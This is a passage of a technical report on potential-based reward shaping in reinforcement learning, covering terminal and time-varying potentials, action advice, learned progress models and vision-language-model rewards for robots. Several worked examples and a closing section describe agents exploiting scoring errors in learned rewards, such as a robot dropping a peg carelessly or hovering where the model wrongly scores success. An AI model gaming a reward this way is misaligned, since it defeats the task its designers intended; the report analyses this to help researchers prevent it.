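The cancellation also explains why an agent can no longer gain shaping reward by going in loops. In Klassen's line of states, the potential-based version of the bonus gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step to the right still earns 3, but a step to the left now loses 3. With the task's own penalty of 1 per step, going right and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did without shaping. With the same change, the bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm's experiment would have lost on one half of each circle the shaping reward it gained on the other.

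### Choosing a potential

Any bounded Φ is safe in this sense, but some are much more useful than others. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy can expect from each state. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that if Φ equals this function, the expected shaped reward in every state is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent can then judge an action from the average reward on that step, without waiting to see how the attempt ends.

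In the peg example, suppose an insertion attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The optimal values are 0.8 at B and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at A. Using these values as potentials gives a shaped reward of 0 for moving from A to B, 0 on average for an insertion attempt, and −0.08 for a step of hovering.

Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the task, so designers use estimates. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step cost 1, so the optimal value was minus the expected number of steps to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With n of these five subgoals completed, the potential was

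Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. If t is 20 and the agent has completed two subgoals, the potential is −10.

A progress model is a learned counterpart of this second formula. Its score differs from the optimal value, because a robot can be 80 per cent of the way through a task and still have only a small chance of finishing it. The theorem doesn't require the two to match, so a potential that overestimates the chance of success gives the agent poorer guidance but leaves the best policy unchanged.

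### In what sense the formula is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of F may lead to suboptimal policies unless we assume more about the task. For any shaping reward that isn't potential-based, there is some Markov decision process in which it changes the optimal policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). This doesn't mean that every such reward is harmful in every task, though people sometimes read it that way.

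For example, potential-based shaping must give the same total shaping reward to two equally long routes between the same two states, because the total depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps. Suppose a learned bonus instead adds 0.1 more to the first route than to the second. If the second route gives 0.05 more task reward, the bonus makes the agent choose the wrong route, but if it gives 0.2 more, the bonus does no harm. Klassen's bonus was likewise harmless or harmful depending on the discount factor.

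A designer who knew the gap between the returns of good and bad behaviour could therefore use other bonuses safely. But people tend to use learned rewards for tasks where nobody knows this gap, so a guarantee that holds for every task is more valuable.

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 proof of the converse relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 under weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Besides adding differences in potential, the simplest such change is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number. Newer methods such as GRM and ADOPS, both designed for novelty bonuses, adjust rewards that aren't differences in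 potential so that adding them also preserves the optimal policies.

### How an attempt ends

The proof requires the potential to be 0 at the end of an episode, but a learned score usually isn't. A progress model gives its highest score to a finished task, and may also give a high score to a failure that looks nearly finished. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that shaping can change the solution the agent learns when the final potential isn't 0. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that developers have to explicitly set the final value of a learned potential to 0, because training won't necessarily do so.

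Suppose the robot has one more option at B. It can drop the peg carelessly, which always fails and ends the episode, but leaves the peg leaning against the hole, a state the progress model scores at 0.8. If the developer uses the model's score as the potential of the final state, the robot earns 0.72 for reaching B and −0.08 for dropping the peg, a return of 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.648. A proper attempt, which succeeds with probability p, is worth 1.71p, so the robot's best policy is to drop the peg carelessly whenever p is below about 0.38. If the potential is 0 at every ending instead, the careless drop is worth 0 and a proper attempt is worth 0.9p.

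The same condition explains why a small constant in a learned reward favours longer attempts. With γ = 0.99, a constant of 0.01 per step is a potential-based reward with Φ = −1 in every state. In a task that never ends, it adds 1 to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends, setting the potential to 0 at the end would add a final reward of 1, which makes up for the steps a shorter attempt missed. A plain constant doesn't include that final reward.

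Time limits also need care when the learning algorithm treats them as the end of the task. Suppose training stops each attempt after 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. A robot that starts at a score of 0 and hovers at 0.8 until time runs out keeps a shaping return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.29. Setting the potential to 0 on the last step removes this return. Algorithms that instead treat the time limit as an interruption and estimate the return that would have followed don't need this correction, provided the estimate also includes the shaping reward.

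### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, but many learned rewards change while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues refitted their preference model to new comparisons throughout training, for example, and Müller and Kudenko (2026) update a potential using a vision-language model's preferences. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. If Φₜ is the version in use at step t, the shaping reward is

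F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The sum still telescopes as long as the program computes each state's potential once, on arrival, and subtracts that same value on departure. The sum then equals −Φ₀(s₀), under the same conditions as before on boundedness and how episodes end.

Suppose the developers update the progress model while the robot is hovering at B, which lowers B's score from 0.8 to 0.5. The robot has already received 0.72 for arriving. With the correct formula, the next step gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35 and every later step of hovering gives −0.05, so the discounted total is 0, as it should be. If the program uses the new score for both states, the next step also gives −0.05. The total is then 0.27, so the robot keeps part of a reward that the update was meant to correct.

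Potential-based shaping is easy to get wrong in algorithms that store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recalculating stored rewards. If the program updates the potential Φ of the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. If it recalculates both with the current model, each stored step has a valid potential-based reward for that version of Φ. The agent then trains on a series of shaped tasks with the same optimal policies, but its value estimates have to adjust each time Φ changes.

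Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming too much when the potential depends on the agent's learning, such as its current policy or value estimates. The guarantee then applies to a larger process that includes those quantities, and doesn't automatically establish invariance for the original task. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the progress model fixed while the agent trains, but the model's errors then go uncorrected.

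### Advice about actions

A potential of the state alone can't express advice such as "push down now", because it gives the same score to every action in that state. Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a is the current action and a′ the next one. The terms cancel as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent has to add the potential back when it chooses what to do.

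Suppose that inserting the peg now has a true expected return of 0.5 and realigning it first has 0.4. The advice assigns a potential of 0.3 to inserting and 0 to realigning. After shaping, the agent learns values of 0.2 for inserting and 0.4 for realigning. If it picks the action with the higher learned value, it realigns, even though inserting has both the higher potential and the higher true return. Adding the potentials back to the learned values restores 0.5 and 0.4.

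Most people and models give advice as a reward for good actions, not as a potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan and three colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which converts such a reward into a potential. The agent learns a second value function, Φ, whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has converged, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and her colleagues argued that if Φ starts at 0, the agent can ignore the correction and pick the action with the highest shaped value.

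This seems implausible, because an agent trained this way ends up with the task reward plus arbitrary advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identifies the mistake. The shaped values at step t differ from the true ones by the current potential, Φₜ, not the initial one, so the original argument holds only for the first state and action the agent visits.

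They confirmed this on a grid of four squares, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the advice gave 1 for each move away from it. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method failed to reach the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. A corrected version that added Φₜ back did reach it. But with good advice, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. As the agent learns about good advice, Φ becomes more and more negative. The correction adds the latest value, which is lower than the values that shaped the earlier rewards, and this discourages the recommended actions.

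Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one value function Q from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. When it acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 100, the weight is 0.5 after 50 episodes and 0 after 100. The agent then acts on the task reward alone, so bad advice can no longer affect the policy it finally learns. This guarantee holds only under the usual conditions for learning the optimal policy without advice.

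PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than the agent without advice on a 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. These are small problems, and Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each case. A fast decay worked better for bad advice and a slow one for good advice, so the best setting depends on the quality of the advice, which a developer may not know in advance. PIES is what this report calls exploration guidance, as is the method that did best in Knox and Stone's comparison on Mountain Car.

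### A learned potential on real robots

Robo-Dopamine, which Tan and colleagues published in December 2025, applies potential-based shaping to a large progress model. The model's training data come from about 3,400 hours of video, with more than 100,000 recordings of robots, simulations and people doing over 350 everyday tasks. Annotators marked the boundaries between sub-tasks, and the researchers sampled the same number of moments from each sub-task. Progress therefore rises as much during a short, delicate insertion as during a long reach, whereas progress based on time alone would rise more during the reach.

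The model compares two moments and predicts the relative change in progress between them. For forward progress, this is the share of the remaining distance the robot has covered, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. For a setback, it is the share of existing progress the robot has lost, so going from 0.8 back to 0.6 counts as −0.25. Because these relative changes lie between −1 and 1, applying them always keeps the progress estimate between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted differences could push it outside that range as errors build up.

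An estimate within that range can still be wrong, so Tan and colleagues combine three estimates. One builds on the estimate for the previous moment, one compares the current view with the start, and one compares the current view with an image of the goal. The standard version averages them. On three real-robot tasks, the full system had a success rate of 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.5 to 70.0 per cent when it used only one of the three estimates.

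An optional consistency check addresses false positives in situations unlike the training data. Let f be the estimate relative to the start and b the estimate relative to the goal, with mean m. Tan and colleagues found that the two tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations, and they turn the disagreement into a weight:

w = exp(−α(|b − f|/m)²),

where α sets how strict the check is (the full formula adds a tiny constant to m to avoid division by zero). The new progress estimate is the old one plus w/2 times a correction, which combines the predicted step and the gap between m and the old estimate. With α = 5, estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 give a weight of 0.91, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.007 and leave the old progress almost unchanged. The check has an obvious weakness, since both estimates come from the same model. If a misleading view raises both equally, they agree and the weight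 is 1.

The final progress estimate becomes the potential in

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r_gold is a reward of 1 for completing the task. Strictly speaking, this Φ depends on the attempt so far and not only on the current state. The shaping terms still cancel if the program stores the estimate on arrival and uses the same number on departure, as with a potential that changes over time. Tan and colleagues' proof also lets the number of steps grow without limit. Real attempts end, so the guarantee requires a potential of 0 at the end regardless of the model's estimate.

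The researchers adapted the progress model to each new task with a single human demonstration and then trained the robot's policy online. The average results were:

| Method | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts needed, real | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Attempts needed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 9.8% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward | 68.0% | 183 | 79.9% | 560 |
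| Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 150 | 81.0% | 395 |

"Attempts needed" means the number of attempts a method took to reach 80 per cent of its own final success rate. The real-robot gain is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shaping, because the sparse-reward baseline was trained with ConRFT and Robo-Dopamine with a different method, Cal-QL. In simulation, final success was almost the same with both rewards, and Robo-Dopamine needed about 30 per cent fewer attempts. This is what we would expect if the sparse reward was already enough to find good policies and shaping mainly made the search faster.

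Tests that removed one component at a time give more direct evidence. Without policy-invariant shaping, success on the three real tasks tested fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent. Tan and colleagues report that the robots learned to reach states that were good enough and then stopped making progress. This matches their analysis of using the plain difference as a reward. If the peg-inserting robot received only that difference, with no separate reward for completion, it would need a chance of success above 0.8 for an attempt to be better than hovering at B.

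Removing the adaptation to a single demonstration also reduced success, to 63.2 per cent. The unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones in unfamiliar situations. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent such losses, because a misleading potential can still keep a robot from learning the best policy in the time available.

### When the same model decides what counts as success

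In the theorem, the task reward R is correct by definition, because it defines the task. Robo-Dopamine has no source for this reward independent of its progress model. To let robots train without a person watching, Tan and colleagues set the completion reward r_gold to 1 whenever estimated progress is at least 0.95. The progress model therefore supplies both the potential and the completion reward, and its errors have different consequences in each role.

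Suppose the model wrongly gives a score of 0.9 to a peg lying beside the hole. The robot earns shaping reward for getting there but loses it when it leaves, or gradually if it stays. If the wrong score is 0.96, the robot also earns the completion reward, which it keeps. Getting the peg to that spot might succeed every time, while a real insertion succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If both take two steps from A, putting the peg beside the hole is worth 0.9 under r_gold and attempting the insertion is worth 0.63. The best policy is then to put the peg beside the hole, and potential-based shaping preserves that preference even though it comes from a scoring error.

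Tan and colleagues tested how well the model judges outcomes. They collected 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally between successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 92.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-5. But even a few errors can matter if the robot can learn to reproduce them. A sensor in the hole, or a person who checks finished attempts, would provide a task reward whose errors differ from the potential's.

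### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

Even when the task reward is correct, an agent at the start of training doesn't know the full expected returns that the theorem uses to compare policies. Suppose the peg-inserting robot uses γ = 0.99. At B, each step of hovering gives a reward of −0.008, and a failed insertion gives −0.8. Hovering forever also gives −0.8 in total, but half of that takes 69 steps to accumulate. Until the robot has learned about these later losses or has succeeded once, hovering looks much better than attempting the insertion.

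A bad potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, according to slides from Brown University, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem doesn't determine whether shaping will speed up or slow down learning over a finite period. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some simple algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Enough experience can correct poor initial estimates, but a robot that trains for only 150 attempts may not get enough.

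## What shaping does to exploration and learning speed

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can help only by changing how the agent learns. It affects which actions the agent repeats early in training, and therefore which parts of the task it explores. This can help the agent succeed for the first time much sooner, but it can also lead the agent into a dead end that it never leaves.

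### Shaping as a set of first guesses

Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values each start higher by the potential Φ of the state. He proved that if both go through the same experience, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

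To see why, suppose that for the peg-inserting robot γ is 0.9, the first learner's Q-values all start at 0, and each update moves a value halfway to its new target. Moving from A, with a potential of 0, to B, with a potential of 0.8, earns the first learner a shaping reward of 0.72, so the value of that move rises to 0.36. The second learner earns nothing for the move, but its values at B start at 0.8, so its discounted target is also 0.72 and the value of the move also rises to 0.36.

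At B, the second learner's values are all 0.8 higher than the first learner's. This doesn't affect its choices, because the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between values. ε-greedy, for example, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value. Under any such rule, shaping and the higher starting values lead to the same behaviour.

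The guidance is therefore weaker than it may seem, because all actions in a new state still start out equal and the potential only affects how the agent judges an action after trying it. For example, after one failed insertion at B, a robot that always picks the action with the higher value will hover 14 times before it tries the insertion again.

Wiewiora warned that if Q-values start below their true level, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start above it and each action always has the same result, the time grows only polynomially. He recommended setting the starting values directly where a program can list all the states. Shaping remains useful with neural networks, whose starting values are harder to set. Shaping is equivalent to setting the starting values only when the potential is fixed, and many learned rewards don't provide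 a fixed potential.

### Why adding a constant changes exploration

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent can use a shaping reward. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. The agent tends to repeat an action whose value rises, and tries something else next time if the value falls. A useful potential should therefore put the shaped reward above this threshold for steps forward and below it for steps back.

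For example, with γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. If a step forward earns 0.03 and a step back earns −0.05, both are below the threshold, and the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, to tell them apart. Subtracting 1 from the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode raises both rewards by 0.05. A step forward now earns 0.08 and a step back earns 0, so the agent repeats the first and drops the second. The subtraction doesn't change the best policy or the ranking of the states.

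Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

The constant also has to offset any reward r that the task gives at every step. The full formula is

c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀,

where c is the number to add to the potential. If each step on the grid costs 1 and Q₀ is 0, c is −20. Final states must keep a potential of 0, so ending the episode anywhere then earns a large shaping reward. Running out of time counted as an ending in this experiment, and some agents kept returning to squares where an earlier attempt had timed out. Training runs either converged very quickly or didn't converge at all.

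The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Of the constants they tried, the one that cancelled the step penalty produced the best policies. In cart-pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, constants that raised the shaping reward made the agents fail almost completely. Somebody has to choose this constant for preference models too, because comparisons don't determine it.

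A positive potential can also penalise slow progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, the potential has to rise by more than 0.008 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. If a robot completes a task steadily over 500 steps and its potential rises from 0 to 1, the potential rises by 0.002 per step, and the shaping reward turns negative about 20 per cent of the way through. If the Q-values start at 0, the first updates then discourage the right actions.

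Small penalties like this can stop exploration altogether. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found this with a hand-written reward in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to discover an invisible path by trial and error, and any step off it sent them back. The five types of network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of attempts. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path didn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never steps off it. But all five success rates fell to 0, because agents that were still learning stopped searching to avoid the penalty. A novelty bonus got them exploring again.

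Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested whether rewards help simply because they are frequent. A reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path raised the success rate of one network, RetNet, from 16 to 75 per cent. An equally frequent but much smaller reward for re-entering familiar squares lowered it to 7 per cent. Adding one of the novelty bonuses to the reward for forward steps reduced success from 75 to 61 per cent, so more encouragement to explore isn't always better.

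### How much searching a good estimate can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how much a good estimate can reduce exploration in one setting. They start from the algorithm UCBVI, which gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. In the worst case, an agent that explores without hints has to visit every state.

Their version also uses an estimate Ṽ of the best return the agent can get from each state. It multiplies the bonus by roughly this estimate, so the agent spends less time on unpromising states. It also caps the agent's own value estimate at βṼ, where β bounds how far Ṽ may fall below the true value.

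The cap lets the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose that the best return from a junction in a maze is 0.8, the state to the left has an estimate of 0.4, and β is 1.5. Turning left can be worth at most 0.6, so once the agent has turned left often enough to know where it leads, it stops turning left and never has to explore the rooms beyond. If the estimate were less reliable and β were 2.5, the cap would be 1.0 and the agent would have to search the left side too.

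Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return the agent loses compared with the best policy over T attempts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S · A · T),

where H is the number of steps per attempt, Ṽ_max the highest estimate, A the number of actions and S the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. By this term, the average loss per attempt depends on √(S/T). If the estimate rules out half the states, the agent therefore needs about half as many attempts to reach the same average loss.

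The proof assumes a finite number of states, a known reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, and a true best return that never exceeds βṼ in any state. A learned reward could easily break the last condition. If a progress model gives a score near 0 to a state on the only good route, the cap makes the agent abandon that route. The bound also doesn't directly cover an agent trained on R + F, because the algorithm uses the estimate in the bonus and the cap instead of adding it as a reward F.

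In simulated mazes, the method learned faster than UCBVI, and the cap usually contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was larger in a maze with a corridor on each side of the start than in a single corridor, where the agent had little to rule out. Less accurate value estimates did little harm on an open grid until they became very poor, but they slowed learning considerably in corridors. Gupta and colleagues created these errors by multiplying each state's true value by a separate random factor. A learned model is more likely to misjudge similar-looking states in the same way, and the agent may find those errors harder to get around.

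### A potential from a small vision-language model

Large vision-language models are expensive to query throughout training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested whether a smaller, less accurate one could still provide a useful potential. In their method, VLM-PBRS, the robot first explores without guidance. After that, the system picks 20 random pairs of images from the robot's experience every 4,000 steps and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then chooses one or neither. A training run of a million steps uses about 5,000 of these choices as labels.

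A second, smaller network learns a score r(s) for each image from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)),

except in states that end the episode, where it is 0. The sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so the potential always stays below 0.9. An agent that ends the episode by reaching the goal earns the goal reward of 1 but loses the potential of the state it came from. With this limit, it still gains at least 0.1. If the potential could rise to 2, the same step could earn −1, and the agent's first success would teach it to avoid the goal. The best policy would be unchanged, but the agent would take longer to find it.

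Müller and Kudenko used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) to label four tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table. They used Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) for three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered simulation. The robot earned a reward of 1 for each step the object was in its goal position. They compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse task reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method whose learned reward they added directly to the task reward. They ran each method five times.

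With the sparse reward, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, but in many runs the robot never reached it and learned nothing. Agents learned faster on average with VLM-PBRS on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two. Adding the learned reward directly worked about as well for opening a window and opening a microwave, but it kept agents from learning good policies on button-press and two of the kitchen tasks.

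To measure label quality, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert attempts and had the model compare them in every combination and order. A model that always chose the same position would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct labels | Choices of the second image | Learning with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 59.4% | 81% | Faster than with the sparse and hand-written rewards |
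| Window-open | 54.7% | 94% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Door-open | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly better than with the sparse reward |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly better than with the sparse reward |
| Microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | 41% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Light-switch | 60.4% | 56% | Faster than with the sparse reward |

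Ovis2 chose the second image in at least 81 per cent of comparisons, but its labels could still be useful. The system orders the images at random, so each comes second about half the time and the bias largely cancels out. The remaining answers can favour the right image, although the system needs more labels to detect this. Agents learned more slowly with 5 labels per batch than with 10, 20 or 40, which all gave similar results.

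Learning speed depends on the task as well as on label accuracy. The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but agents learned them more slowly and less reliably than button-press and window-open because the robot and the scene are more complex. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door-open task with a program that gave correct labels a fixed percentage of the time, and ran each accuracy setting 20 times. Agents learned faster as accuracy increased, and labels improved on chance-level ones from about 60 per cent accuracy.

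Agents trained with mostly wrong labels tended to do worse than the sparse-reward agents early in training, but Müller and Kudenko report that every shaped setting eventually beat the sparse reward, even with all the labels wrong. They suggest that a potential may help the robot explore more efficiently even when it points in the wrong direction. If so, part of the improvement comes from moving the robot around more rather than from the task information in the labels. A randomly chosen potential would have been a useful comparison.

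The comparison with the sparse reward is also weakened by a difference in memory size, which could itself affect learning speed. VLM-PBRS trained on the latest 200,000 steps of experience, and the sparse-reward agents trained on the latest million. The comparison with RL-VLM-F is fairer because both methods used the same memory size and labelling prompt. It suggests that using the learned score as a potential is safer than adding it directly when labels are unreliable.

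### When the guidance leads to a dead end

Even an accurate score can hinder an agent if the route to the goal first leads away from it, as in Mountain Car. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a maze with a reward of 1 if it reached the goal and otherwise minus the distance between its final position and the goal. Reaching the goal earned the highest reward, but in all five runs the agent learned to enter a corridor at the top of the maze, which brought it closer to the goal, and never found the route there.

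Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same starting point towards the same goal. Unless an attempt reaches the goal, its reward is

min[0, (distance to the other attempt's endpoint) − (distance to the goal)].

Suppose one attempt ends in a dead end 2 metres from the goal, and the other ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the first. The second attempt earns 4 − 5 = −1. If it had also ended in the dead end, it would have earned −2. Under the plain distance reward, the dead end would have earned more, −2 against −5. The algorithm usually updates only on the attempt that ended farther from the goal, unless the closer one succeeded or the two ended close together. This keeps the agent from learning to return to the dead end.

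With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs. Hindsight experience replay and a curiosity bonus, two methods that learn from the sparse reward without the distance bonus, each succeeded in only one of five runs. Sibling Rivalry requires a task that the experimenter can restart from the same position, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a physical robot.

A similarity reward can create a dead end of its own by scoring the wrong position too highly. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took such a reward from LIV, a vision-language model built for robotics, multiplied it by 0.05 and added it to the task reward in ten Meta-World tasks. On the door-open task, the robot moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. The robot never succeeded, so the task reward could not correct this behaviour.

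Adding the LIV reward lowered the average success rate over the ten tasks from 37 to 28 per cent. On door-open the rate fell from 50 per cent to 0, but on a simple reaching task it rose from 60 to 80 per cent. Adding a reward from CLIP left the average almost unchanged, at 38 per cent. Each result comes from five runs.

FuRL adds two steps to counter this. The first, relay, uses a second agent that learns only from the task reward. The two agents take turns controlling the robot within each attempt and learn from the same experience. If the similarity reward keeps one agent stuck in the wrong place, the other can move the robot away. The system stops alternating once it has collected 2,500 observations from successful attempts.

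The second step, alignment, adjusts the similarity reward by training two small networks on top of LIV's image and text embeddings. Before the first success, the networks rank observations by how close they are to an image of the goal. After it, they learn to score observations from successful attempts above those from failures, and later observations within a success above earlier ones.

Relay alone raised the average success rate from 28 to 54 per cent. Adding alignment raised it to 70 per cent without a goal image and 76 per cent with one. Without relay, the agent failed completely on the hardest exploration problems, door-open and a button-pressing task, because it never produced the successful attempts that alignment learns from. When Fu and colleagues changed the goal position in every attempt, the benefit was smaller. FuRL's success rate was 64.6 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent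 for the task reward alone. No method solved the peg-inserting or pick-and-place tasks, where the robot has to grasp an object and then move it.

### Using the signal to decide where to explore

A learned reward can send the agent to states where the score is uncertain, rather than only to those where it is high. RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains several reward models on people's preferences and gives the agent a bonus where their predictions disagree. Suppose three models all give one state a score of 0.5 and give another state scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The second state has a lower average, 0.4, but its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the bonus equals the standard deviation, the second state's total is about 0.64, so the agent prefers it to the first, which stays at 0.5. Once people have compared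 enough clips of the second state, the models should agree more closely and the bonus should shrink.

*UBP2* (2026) extends this idea to an agent that plans ahead. It uses several models each for the reward, the environment's behaviour and the long-term value, and chooses plans with high expected return or high uncertainty. It also asks people to compare clips that have a high predicted reward and on which the models disagree strongly, so exploration and labelling support each other. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than the methods it was compared with. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share.

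HuGE, the method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), uses human feedback only to choose where exploration begins. The feedback trains a goal selector, which picks a promising state from those the agent has already reached. The agent returns to this state and takes random actions for a fixed number of steps. HuGE relabels each attempt with the state it reached and trains the policy on the result. If a robot tries to reach a shelf but ends up at a table, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach the table.

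HuGE is therefore a way to guide exploration. Poor feedback wastes time, but the agent still learns correctly how to reach the places it visits. The method suits tasks whose goal can be described as a state to reach. It is less suitable when how the agent behaves matters as much as where it ends up.

### When shaping is not worth its cost

Shaping may add little speed if the task already provides frequent, useful rewards. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed. The basic reward already measured at every step how well the humanoid matched that speed. They added hand-written rewards for posture, height and joint positions, either directly or as potentials, and trained each version ten times. The version with potentials learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly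 higher score on the basic reward.

The potentials were much easier to tune, however. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its chosen value. With direct rewards, high weights made the robot improve its posture but run less well, while the results with potentials changed much less. This lower sensitivity could help with learned rewards, whose scale is often arbitrary.

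Jeon and colleagues found that discounting in the shaping reward made training unstable, so for the benchmark they set γ to 1 in that reward and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. The shaping reward is then the difference in score. Unlike the exact formula, it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but this did little harm in a running task with frequent rewards.

The starting policy's success rate is a useful guide to how much shaping can help. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Shaping may still save time, as in Robo-Dopamine's simulated tasks, but the robot can learn without it. If the robot succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.5 per cent, and it needs guidance from something other than its own successes. Shaping is a poor source of that guidance if the labels are no better than chance or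 the score is highest in a place from which the robot can't finish the task.

Producing the shaping signal also has to take less time and effort than gathering the experience it saves. Jeon and colleagues could train 4,096 simulated robots in parallel in about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. When simulation is that fast, collecting thousands of labels for a small gain in speed makes little sense. A physical robot makes one attempt at a time and may need a person to reset the scene after each one, so saving even a few dozen attempts can be worth the labelling.

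## How exploitation shows itself in games and robots

An agent's learned reward rises during training both when the agent learns the task and when it learns to exploit the reward model's errors. To tell the two apart, experimenters also record the true reward, which they take from a simulator's internal state or a separate check of the outcome and do not use in training. In most of the experiments below, the learned reward replaced the task reward.

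### A learned reward that held up

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, watched for exploitation and didn't see any. They used CLIP, as Rocamonde and colleagues did, but didn't reward the raw similarity between image and goal. Instead, they made the goal compete with a fixed sample of other goals. If s_g is the similarity between the current image and the agent's goal g, the estimated probability that the agent has achieved g is

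p = exp(s_g/τ) / Σ exp(s_l/τ),

where the sum runs over g and the competing goals l, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. The agent earns 1 if p is above a threshold, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

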